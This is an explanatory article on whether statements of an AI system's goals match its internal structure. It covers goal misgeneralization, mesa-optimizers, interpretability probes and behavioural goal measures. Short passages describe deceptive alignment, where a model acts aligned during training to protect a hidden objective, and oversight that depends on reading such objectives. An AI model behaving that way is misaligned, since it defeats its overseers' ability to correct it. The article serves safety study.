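# Whether descriptions of an AI system's objectives match its internal structure

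## What is compared with what

An objective description is a short statement, in ordinary words or as a formula, of what a system pursues. People often say, for example, that a chess program tries to win or that a chat assistant aims to be helpful and honest. A good description lets an outsider predict what a system will do without studying how it works. But most current AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes an objective into a neural network as a line of code. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system performs well, and researchers then have to find out what the resulting network computes. An objective description may match that computation closely, loosely or not at all.

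### The cheese in the corner

A program might be trained to steer a mouse through mazes. Each maze has a new layout, but the mouse always starts at the bottom left and the cheese is always in the top-right corner. The program earns one point when the mouse reaches the cheese and nothing otherwise. After long practice, the mouse gets there quickly, even in new layouts. "It wants the cheese" and "it goes to the top-right corner" both fit every run so far. They lead to different predictions only when somebody puts the cheese elsewhere. The mouse should then go to the cheese if the first description is right, and to the empty corner if the second is right.

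The example is simplified but has a real counterpart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the idea to a 2019 proposal by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Langosco, Koch and colleagues built it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and their agent ignored the relocated cheese and ran to the corner. Psychologists have long run the same kind of test on animals. They move the water in a rat's maze and watch whether the rat, with little retraining, stops visiting the old spot. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) explains that they count stopping as evidence of a goal and suspect a habit if the rat keeps going back. The mouse is harder to classify than the rat, because running to an empty corner looks like a habit, but finding the way there through an unfamiliar layout takes more than a fixed routine of turns.

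### Four things the word "objective" can mean

The training objective is the quantity that training rewards or minimises, which here is one point for reaching the cheese. The intended objective is what the developers want. The two are easy to confuse, and Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective" for the reward itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes them because a reward can fail to express what the developers want. If they want a mouse that finds cheese anywhere, the reward is adequate and the fault lies in their choice of mazes. But the reward itself is wrong if they want the mouse to carry the cheese home.

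The intended objective of a chat assistant can fill a long document. In *Claude's Constitution*, the AI company Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it intends for its model Claude, but acknowledges that the behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

The behavioural objective is the goal that best predicts what the system does. An observer can estimate it from runs through the maze with Bayes' rule, which is how Langosco and colleagues formalise the idea. Write $\tau$ for a run:

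$$\frac{P(\text{corner}\mid\tau)}{P(\text{cheese}\mid\tau)}=\frac{P(\tau\mid\text{corner})}{P(\tau\mid\text{cheese})}\times\frac{P(\text{corner})}{P(\text{cheese})}$$

While the cheese sits in the corner, both goals give the same reward, so the middle fraction equals 1 and the observer's odds stay the same even after ten thousand training runs. If the cheese is moved and the agent runs past it to the empty corner, that single run shifts the odds sharply. Several goals would still explain the run, such as "go up and right" or "get as far from the start as possible". Langosco and colleagues had the same problem with a platform game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. Their agent might have learned to move right or to move towards the wall, and they needed extra experiments to favour "move right".

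It is harder to infer drives and beliefs from behavior in language models than in animals. An observer can safely assume that an animal has drives such as feeding and fleeing, and can then infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's drives and beliefs are both uncertain, so many combinations of them fit the same behavior, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out.

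The internal objective is a structure inside the network that serves as its criterion for selecting actions, though a network may not have one. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system "is optimized to do" from what it "optimizes for", using the example of a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. The mouse's network might compare routes by whether they end at the cheese or by whether they end in the corner. Or it might have no internal objective, only a set of reactions to local patterns of walls that training kept because they led to reward.

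"It wants the cheese" can therefore be true or false depending on which objective it describes. It is true of the training objective, and of the intended objective if the developers care about cheese. It fails as a description of the behavioural objective once the cheese moves. Whether it is true of the internal objective is still open at that point, because nobody has examined the system's internal structure.

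### What there is to look at inside

A neural network is a series of layers that each do simple arithmetic. The input, such as the pixels of a maze, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new list to the next layer. For the mouse, the last layer produces a score for each of the four directions. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations, which are the numbers each layer computes, change with every input. A hypothesis about what the network tracks in a particular maze is therefore about its activations.

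In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the program acts and collects points, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight to make the actions that earned more points more likely. The reward is outside the network. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a trained network's output no longer depends on the training objective, so the mouse runs the same way when nobody counts points. If anything in the network represents cheese or corners, it developed because it helped to earn points in the training mazes.

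A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes probabilities for the next piece, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next piece more likely. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the next stages as further training on hand-picked examples, then reinforcement learning that rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. A chat assistant therefore has several training objectives in sequence, none of which is literally "be helpful and honest".

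### Tools for reading and changing activations

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods that researchers use to study activations. The basic unit is the feature, a direction or pattern in the activations that tracks something a person can name. A single neuron, one number in the list, often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for combinations of neurons. In the mouse's network, for example, a weighted sum of activations might rise whenever the cheese is near the right-hand edge.

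A probe tests for a quantity that the researcher chooses in advance. The researcher records the activations $h$ on many mazes, notes where the cheese was in each, and trains a small model, often just $\hat{y}=Wh+b$, to predict the position from the activations. A powerful probe can compute the position itself rather than read it from the activations, or rely on accidental patterns in the data. Researchers often check for this by training the same probe on random labels and measuring how much worse it does.

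A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary $D$ of directions without any such advance guess. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few of these directions, $h\approx Dz$, with most entries of $z$ at zero. Researchers then name an entry based on which inputs make it nonzero, but the name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

Steering means adding a chosen vector $v$ to the activations $h$ while the network runs, giving $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. One simple way to compute $v$ is to take the average activations on mazes with cheese on the left and subtract the average on mazes with cheese on the right. If adding $v$ makes the mouse turn left, then $v$ has some influence on the mouse's movements.

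An interchange intervention is more exact. The researcher runs the network on two mazes, then repeats the first run with part of the activations copied in from the second. If the copied activations encode the cheese's position and the network uses them to steer, the mouse in the first maze should head for where the cheese is in the second. Causal abstraction is the formal theory of when the results of such swaps show that a network matches a simpler model.

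### Three senses of correspondence

A description of an AI system's objectives matches the system in the predictive sense if it predicts the system's behaviour. It matches in the representational sense if the network encodes the things the description mentions. It matches in the causal sense if changing what the network encodes changes the behaviour as the description implies.

A description of a goal can predict a network's behavior even if nothing in the network represents that goal. Suppose researchers place the cheese in different parts of the maze, and "it goes to the top-right corner" correctly predicts nearly every run. The network might still contain nothing that represents the corner. The mouse would reach the same place in most layouts if the network just favored up and right at each fork and avoided short dead ends. A poorly designed probe wouldn't reveal this either. Because the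 corner never moves, a probe that always outputs "top right" scores perfectly without using the activations. To test whether the network represents the corner, researchers would have to vary the maze's size or shape so that the corner's position changes.

Representation can also hold without causal correspondence. The cheese is a yellow patch in the input image, and layers that detect colours and edges will pass on its position whether or not later layers use it. A probe might locate the cheese to the exact square. But if a researcher swapped in the activations for cheese at the bottom left and the mouse still ran to the top-right corner, the network would be encoding the cheese's position without using it to choose where to go. Even without that experiment, the probe's success wouldn't show that the mouse seeks cheese, since a mouse that avoided cheese would also need to know its position.

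Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, measured a gap between what a probe can recover from a network's activations and what the network uses. They trained a twelve-layer image network to count squares and rectangles. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each patch of the image, plus a summary list from which it produces the answer. In the final layers, a probe on a patch with an object in it recovered the total count more than 90 per cent of the time, yet copying that patch's activations in from another image no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying the activations for an object's patch from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two. A probe's success or failure therefore does not establish whether the network uses the activations being probed. The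 study tested one small network on an artificial task, so it does not show how often such mismatches occur.

The causal test can also mislead. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance, where disturbing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, meaning what the component does. In an example they take from neuroscience, suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions downstream, so its effect overstated what the region itself contributes. Similarly, deleting the cheese feature might make the mouse dither. That result would fit a mouse that seeks cheese, a mouse that uses the yellow patch as a landmark for the corner, or a network that works badly on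 activations unlike those in its training. Writing in a different position for the cheese is a better experiment, because only the cheese-seeking account implies that the mouse will go there.

When an intervention at one site has no effect, it may mean only that the researcher intervened in the wrong place. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded the rough location of a goal square from a language model moving about a grid. Swapping activations at a single layer did not change the model's moves, but swapping them across all layers at once, at certain positions in the text, did.

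### Why a good forecast may not be enough

Two mice in a maze can be controlled by different networks, one that steers toward the cheese and one that steers toward the corner. If every test maze has its cheese in the corner, both mice earn the same score, and more tests of that kind can't distinguish them. Moving the cheese would. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that two models with identical outputs may run very different computations, one of which breaks when conditions change. Langosco and colleagues add that a capable system with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incapable one, because it pursues that goal skillfully.

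Researchers can easily test what the mouse is pursuing by moving the cheese. But developers of a language model cannot list every way its later use will differ from their tests, and the model may detect that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour. An agent may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, as Arghal and colleagues note, so failure alone does not show that it was pursuing something else.

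How much examining a system's internals could add depends on what an objective is, and researchers disagree about that. One view is that an objective is a part of the network that serves as a criterion for choosing among actions, and that an investigator could in principle find it. Another view, which goes back to philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, is that an objective is a pattern in behaviour, so a system has a goal when attributing that goal to it explains and predicts what it does. A third view is that training seldom produces a single objective of either kind, and instead produces many drives that different situations trigger or, in a language model, something closer to a character.

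## The view that an objective is a part of the network

If an objective is a part of the network, two mice that behave identically can have different objectives, and a mouse that always finds the cheese can have none. Hubinger and colleagues give the best-known version of this view. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. Because this definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, behaviour alone cannot show whether the system is an optimizer. If two mice took the same path, one whose network compared routes by where they end would be an optimizer, but one that only reacted to nearby walls would not.

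Training is also a search through possible settings of the weights for ones that score well. It may sometimes produce a network that itself performs a search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the criterion it searches by a mesa-objective, which is the most clear-cut kind of internal objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes the whole network by the algorithm it runs and does not imply a smaller agent inside it.

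### Why training might produce a search

Noughts and crosses doesn't call for a search, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to pay off where tasks vary widely, and they give a rough model of why. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of task, each of which needs its own strategy. Training has a budget of $P$ bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidates. It can spend $f(x)$ of that budget on a network that does $x$ bits of searching every time it runs, and the rest on tuning the network's responses in advance. The tuning has to cover all $N$ kinds, so each gets only a share, but the search works at full strength on whatever task comes up. The best amount of search is then

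$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]$$

If $f$ rises smoothly and ever more steeply, and the budget is large enough, the maximum lies where $f'(x)=N$. An extra bit of search is worth adding as long as it takes less than $N$ bits of training effort. This condition is much easier to meet with a million kinds of maze than with one. The model is crude, as its authors say. It treats every kind of task as wholly unlike the others, but real mazes have much in common, and a habit that works in one often works in another.

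A second argument is that a general method for finding paths takes less space to write down than a list of every turn in a long maze. If training favours networks with short descriptions, it might produce the general method even when it uses only one maze. Training a network to predict people could also lead to search, because people often plan. To predict them well, the network may need a way to reason about plans, which it could then use to make its own.

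Other pressures make search less likely. A limit on computing time favours ready-made reactions. Training also moves in small steps, and it may never reach a search algorithm if partly built versions do not improve performance. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues called the conditions for mesa-optimization "very poorly understood" and expected it mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents the idea in much the same form, and applies it to next-word prediction as well as to training by reward.

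### How an internal objective can differ from the reward

Training judges a network by what it does. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the strategy that the network follows. If the network chooses the best strategy by its own criterion, Hubinger and colleagues describe the situation with two nested searches:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{training}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{internal}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

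The internal objective affects the first search only through the strategy it leads to. Any two internal objectives that lead to the same strategy in training therefore score the same.

In one example, a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else in the environment turns it on. The reward is for light from the lamp. A network that maximises button presses and one that maximises light will both press the button as often as they can. A careful observer could work out from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp. Training cannot use the delay to select the light-maximising network, because it selects networks only by their behaviour.

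There is also a reason to expect a network to learn a substitute for the training objective. Working out how each action affects a distant reward takes computation, and a network that pursues a nearer proxy can use that computation to make better plans. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to realise that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Evolution gave children a dislike of pain instead. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an analogy, and say they don't expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny.

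A mistaken belief can hide the difference between a system's objective and the intended one for a long time. "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot cleans well because it believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist. Once it learns otherwise, it stops being useful, although its objective has not changed. An inspector who could read the objective would have been warned of this, but the robot's cleaning record could not have revealed it. The worst case is deceptive alignment, in which a model understands that it is in training and behaves as its developers wish so that training leaves its own objective alone.

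### A wider definition

A thermostat has a target temperature but does no searching, so it falls outside the definition of an optimizer. Under a wider definition that covers thermostats, an internal objective is the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to pick actions that lead to its target. *Internal Target Information for AI Oversight* uses "action-selection mechanism" for whatever in the agent chooses its actions, whether by planning or by a fixed rule. In a chess engine, a search algorithm generates lines of play, and the criterion is the evaluation function that scores the positions they reach. If that function scored lost positions highest, the same search would select moves that lead to a loss. In a thermostat, the criterion is the constant it compares with the room temperature.

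*Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents* works through, on paper, how a small neural network could hold such a constant. The network receives the room temperature $T$ and has two hidden neurons, where $\mathrm{ReLU}$ replaces any negative number with zero:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(T^*-T),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(T-T^*)$$

The network turns on the radiator if $h_1\ge h_2$ and the air conditioning otherwise. With a target $T^*$ of 20 degrees and a room at 17, $h_1$ is 3 and $h_2$ is 0, so the radiator comes on. The number 20 appears in the network as a bias, a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted input, and changing it changes the temperature of the room.

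But the number 20 doesn't have to appear in the network. Doubling the weights and biases that feed the hidden neurons, and halving the weights that lead out of them, gives a network that behaves identically but contains 40 instead of 20. An investigator has to divide the bias by the weight that feeds the same neuron to recover the target, so even in a network with two hidden neurons, the target is a relation between numbers.

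The same notes describe a planner that guides a mouse to a yellow star in a maze that also contains a red gem. It simulates each possible plan and scores the result by the distance between the mouse at $(x_m,y_m)$ and the star at $(x_s,y_s)$:

$$V=-\big(|x_m-x_s|+|y_m-y_s|\big)$$

The score is highest, at zero, when the mouse is on the star. No single weight represents "get to the star", but somebody who had found the part of the network that computes $V$ could try many inputs and see that the score is always highest at the star. Swapping the star's weights with the gem's would send the mouse to the gem without damaging what the network has learned about the maze.

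This planner computes the star's position afresh in each maze, so that information is in the activations. Its preference for stars over gems is the same in every maze and is in the weights. Information computed at run time should be easier to find, because an investigator can move the star and look for activations that change with it. The preference never varies within one network, so a probe on activations has no variation to detect.

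In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to identify a network's task from its raw weights, and neither kind did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different settings of the weights can serve the same goal. Their result supports only the narrower conclusion that goals can be hard to read from raw weights. A network's weights determine everything it computes, so any difference in what two networks have learned must be somewhere in their weights, even though these probes did not detect it.

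### The argument that the information must be there

*Internal Target Information for AI Oversight* gives a reason to expect something to find, even in networks that nobody yet knows how to read. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent brings about the same kind of outcome in many settings, and different settings call for different actions.
2. It can do so reliably only if its action-selection mechanism distinguishes actions that lead to the outcome from actions that don't.
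3. The mechanism cannot distinguish them without using information about the outcome.
4. The mechanism is inside the agent and operates before the outcome occurs.

The agent therefore contains and uses information about its target before it reaches the target. An overseer who could read that information would have time to shut the agent down.

The first premise depends on the need for different actions. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so it needs no information about the black hole to get there.

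The third premise is true, but the information it guarantees may be much less than a representation of the goal. The mouse that just favours up and right at every fork uses some information about the corner but doesn't need to represent it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that learns to find cheese but registers it only as something yellow. They also cite brain recordings from real mice, in which neurons tracked the animal's progress through a task instead of the goal at the end.

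A defender can accept all this, because the argument's conclusion is only that the network contains information the agent uses. An overseer who discovered that the mouse looks for something yellow would expect it to approach a lemon left in the maze. The greater problem, which *Internal Target Information for AI Oversight* acknowledges, is that the information will probably be extremely hard to detect and interpret in an arbitrary neural network.

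### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers who found activations that track cheese would still have to learn which proposition the system represents and what attitude it takes to that proposition. "Cheese" is a concept, while "the mouse is at the cheese" is a proposition, which can be true or false. A system can take different attitudes to the same proposition: believing it, wanting it, fearing it or merely supposing it for the sake of argument. An objective is a proposition together with an attitude like wanting. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. It might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if researchers knew the complete proposition, they would still have to answer the most important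 question, which is what attitude the system takes to it, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

Chalmers proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which a system can have without having a mind. A thermostat, for example, can have them when it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70. He also thinks researchers may need to refine everyday categories such as belief and desire, or even drop some, to explain AI systems well.

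Chalmers's central proposal is thought logging. A thought logger would take a network's structure, weights and activations, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, the list might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move, then the move. A complete list could be infinite, because each belief commits the believer to endless trivial consequences. A practical logger would keep only the attitudes that are active or important. Better versions would also record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. Chalmers treats this as a long-term project, and no existing method comes close to achieving it.

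Existing methods are weakest at identifying goals. Chalmers divides the evidence for what an internal state represents into information (what in the world the state correlates with) and use (what the state causes). Probes depend on information. To train one, researchers need to know the right answer in each case. For a belief about a board game, they can look at the board, but they have no similar record of a system's goals.

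Sparse autoencoders don't need right answers in advance, but they mostly find concepts. Researchers who applied one to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. This is evidence that the feature affects the model's output as well as carrying information about the bridge, but it doesn't show that the model represents any proposition about the bridge or has an attitude to one. Another feature was active when the model flattered people. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone the goal of being sycophantic.

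Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is already in the form of propositions and sometimes includes the model's goals, so it would serve as a thought log if it were accurate. Chalmers warns that it is often wrong about the reasons for an answer and is likely to leave out important attitudes.

### Finding the mechanism

The wider definition suggests properties to search for. An internal objective should carry information about the target. In a complex environment, it should draw on facts about the current situation, probably as abstractions such as "where the star is" rather than as raw pixels. It should also come before the outcome in the chain of causes, and the action-selection mechanism should use it. These properties narrow the search, but they don't separate what an agent wants from what it needs to know. The layout of the walls and the mouse's own position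 have nearly all of them too, and a mouse that avoids the star uses the star's position as much as one that seeks it.

Defenders reply that examining the mechanism would reveal the distinction. In the star-seeking planner, positions are inputs to the evaluation function, and the preference is in how the function scores them. An investigator who had isolated the function could see at once whether it rewards closeness or distance. *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents* calls isolating the function the hardest step, because the investigator must find the right part of the network and show that its outputs are evaluations.

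One shortcut would be to train an agent until it knows its environment well, train it further on a different reward, and treat the change in its weights as the change in its objective. This works only if the agent works out each action from a stored objective. Otherwise, the further training also changes its ready-made responses, and perhaps its knowledge of the environment, and the weight change mixes all of these together. There is also no reason to assume that reversing the weight change would reverse the objective. Averaging the weight changes from many unrelated second rewards might cancel some of the noise.

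Another approach is to train a probe on all of the agent's internals to predict the outcome the agent will bring about, and then study what the probe relies on. But if the agent is already deceiving its overseers, the probe will learn the objective the agent pursues to deceive them. The notes suggest monitoring the structure the probe relies on for sudden changes, which would help only if the agent also used that structure for its real objective.

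Researchers have made some progress on small agents. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives evidence that agents playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban plan internally, but this evidence does not yet show what criterion they use to plan.

### Networks with no single criterion

A network may have no distinct part that is its objective. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay critical of arguments that AI systems will scheme against people, disputes the idea that an AI has a "goal slot" whose contents an all-purpose engine then pursues. The essay argues that keeping goals separate from the means of achieving them is inefficient, because the engine has to retain knowledge that would matter only for other goals and cannot exploit the quirks of the task at hand. On this account, training should instead produce many rules of thumb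 that different situations trigger, and people may then choose to summarise the resulting behaviour as a goal. *Searching for Goals*, an attempt to find and edit the goals of a small agent, partly fits this account. The agent had goal-dependent reflexes that the researchers could partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning that they could redirect.

Hubinger and colleagues can accept that result, since they say that a trained network need not have an internal objective. Their claim is about the networks that do have one, and they worry most about systems that pursue distant outcomes in unfamiliar conditions, where ready-made reactions are least likely to be enough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who studies long-term wanting in toy models, makes a related point in a 2025 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He suggests that there may be less reason to fear losing control of an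 AI if it has no long-term want that more resources would help to satisfy. Limiting the claim to networks with an internal objective protects the view but also narrows it, because it leaves open how many real systems have one.

The essay also raises a harder objection, which applies even to a system with an obvious criterion inside it. In its example, a hospital planner asks a language model for many possible operation plans, scores each with a classifier trained to estimate the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. The planner's choices depend partly on which plans the language model tends to propose, even though "it minimises the risk of lawsuits" sounds like a description of its objective. If it compares enough plans, the winner will be one that exploits the classifier's errors, such as an instruction to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate.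 The essay concludes that even unlimited internal search need not make a system pursue its inner objective coherently.

Hubinger and colleagues allowed for this objection in a footnote, where they say they assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The hospital planner does have a part that serves as its criterion, and an investigator could find it. But the ordinary-language label for that part is inadequate, because it describes the classifier's purpose and its rough behaviour on familiar plans, but not the scores it gives to strange ones. To predict what the planner will choose, the investigator would need the scoring function itself, including its errors, and some knowledge of the available plans.

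## The view that an objective is a pattern in behaviour

If an objective is a pattern in behaviour, two mice that would act alike in every maze have the same goal, however different their networks are. Philosophers call this view interpretationism. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, attribute it to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has beliefs and desires when attributing them lets an interpreter make sense of its behaviour as rational. Davidson thought a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about a speaker's beliefs. Dennett wrote that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. On this view, finding nothing in the mouse's network that stands for cheese would not refute the claim that the mouse wants the cheese.

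This view seems to give even a thermometer objectives, since somebody could predict its reading by supposing that it believes the room is warm and wants to report it. Dennett answers that such descriptions count only where they explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does, and for a thermometer they don't. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give a case where they do. In Smallville, a simulated town whose residents run on a language model, one resident's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The resident went round the town inviting everyone and asking what activities they would like. Little besides the party connects these conversations. The goal was also written in a text file that the program fed to the language model, so an account in terms of internal parts gives the same answer here. The two views would give different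 answers for an agent that held the same conversations without any such file.

The pattern has to include what a system would do as well as what it has done. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held a closely related view, defined desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On that definition, the mouse that runs to the corner never wanted the cheese, even though every recorded run ended there, because it was already disposed to run past the cheese if somebody moved it. Including dispositions makes the view more plausible, but it also means nobody ever observes the whole pattern.

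### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's test into a number. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A system is goal-directed towards some outcome to the extent that "it is optimising for that outcome" predicts its choices better than guessing at random. For a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a candidate goal $U$,

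$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\hat\pi(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system can observe when it makes the decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The first term is the score of a forecaster $\hat\pi$ who assumes that the system pursues $U$, and the last term is the score of a forecaster who gives every option the same probability. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages the difference between these scores over the system's actual behaviour.

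For each achievable average level of success at $U$, the set $\Pi_U$ contains the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. This randomness is the "maximum entropy" in the name, and it ensures that the forecast depends on no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. If the set held only a policy that pursues $U$ perfectly, a single mistake would ruin the forecast, and no clumsy agent could count as having a goal. The outer maximum then picks the policy in the set that best predicts the system's behaviour.

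Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, left or right with equal probability. It can smell which end, and it picks the cheese side in nine of ten choices. Let $U$ be $+1$ for getting the cheese and $-1$ for missing it. The forecasters in $\Pi_U$ then predict the cheese side with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the mouse pursues its goal. The best fit is $\beta=\ln 3$, which gives 0.9. The scores, in natural logarithms, are

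$$0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1\approx-0.325,\qquad \ln\tfrac12\approx-0.693,\qquad \mathrm{MEG}\approx 0.693-0.325\approx 0.37$$

A score of 0.37 nats per choice is modest evidence, but it adds up over repeated choices. If the mouse chooses the cheese side nine times out of ten, the results favour the cheese forecaster over coin-flipping by about 40 to 1. A mouse that always chooses the cheese side scores 0.69 nats per choice, the maximum with two options, and a mouse that wanders at random scores zero.

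A mouse that avoids the cheese in nine of ten choices also scores 0.37, with $\beta=-\ln 3$. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such avoidance is no more likely than pursuit to be accidental, and they mention that a minus sign on the score would distinguish the two. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best $\beta$ halves. The score is always zero for an outcome that the system's choices cannot affect.

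Researchers can also use the measure to search for a goal that nobody has specified, by trying many utility functions and keeping the best predictor. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small grid world with a cliff and a gusty wind. They varied the length of the goal region from one to four squares and computed the best policy for each version. For the reward that defined the task, the score dropped from 37.8 with one goal square to 18.9 with four, because more policies do well on an easier task, which makes success weaker evidence of trying. The utility functions found by the search scored between 32 and 35 throughout. (With one square, the search's score was slightly below the true reward's, which can happen because the search finds only a lower bound.) The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching those squares predicted its behaviour better than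 the training reward did, and the behavioural objective can therefore be narrower than the training objective even when the agent is perfect.

Researchers still have to choose which variables MEG considers. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions, so finding that a language model is directed towards its own text is uninformative. If the researchers leave out the outcome that matters, the score is misleadingly low. MEG also has trouble separating ends from means. If the mouse's moves affect its meal only through whether it stands beside the cheese, it must score at least as high for standing there as for eating. And if the cheese is always in the corner, MEG gives the cheese and the corner the same score because both goals predict the same behaviour, which is also why the observer's odds in Bayes'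 rule never change.

### Trying and being able

The mouse that errs once in ten choices might be half-hearted about cheese, or it might have a cold. MEG gives 0.37 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate willingness from ability by comparing what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it used all the ability it has:

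$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full ability}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

$R$ is the return, or total reward, on the task. A score of 1 means that the system did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose the mouse chooses the right side 90% of the time, and random choice would succeed 50% of the time. If its nose can identify the right side only 90% of the time, the mouse scores $(0.9-0.5)/(0.9-0.5)=1$. If its nose is perfect, the same behaviour scores $(0.9-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.8$.

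To estimate the "full ability" term for language models, Everitt and colleagues used tasks that break into separate parts. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had random noise of about 10 per cent. In a separate test, the only job was to estimate one block's height. The researchers took the errors from that test, simulated 10,000 times which blocks a model with such errors would choose, and compared the simulated towers with the real ones. With four blocks, two picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model's measuring skill would get it to 16.8 and it builds 16.2, its score is $1.2/1.8$, or about 0.67. (These figures are only an illustration.)

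The other tasks required two towers of nearly equal height. One tested thinking alone. A second added building the towers, with a 20 per cent chance that any action would go wrong and a 20 per cent chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. A third added measurement. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task at each number of blocks from three to five.

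Most of the models fell short of full use of their abilities. All of them took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use, and the data do not rule out that they reached it. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but left a clear gap. The length of the conversation did not explain most of the gap, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation.

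The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. That seems plausible, but every task involved stacking blocks. They also left out the reasoning models of the time, which kept making up the environment's replies, so the ranking is weak evidence about later systems that reason at length before acting.

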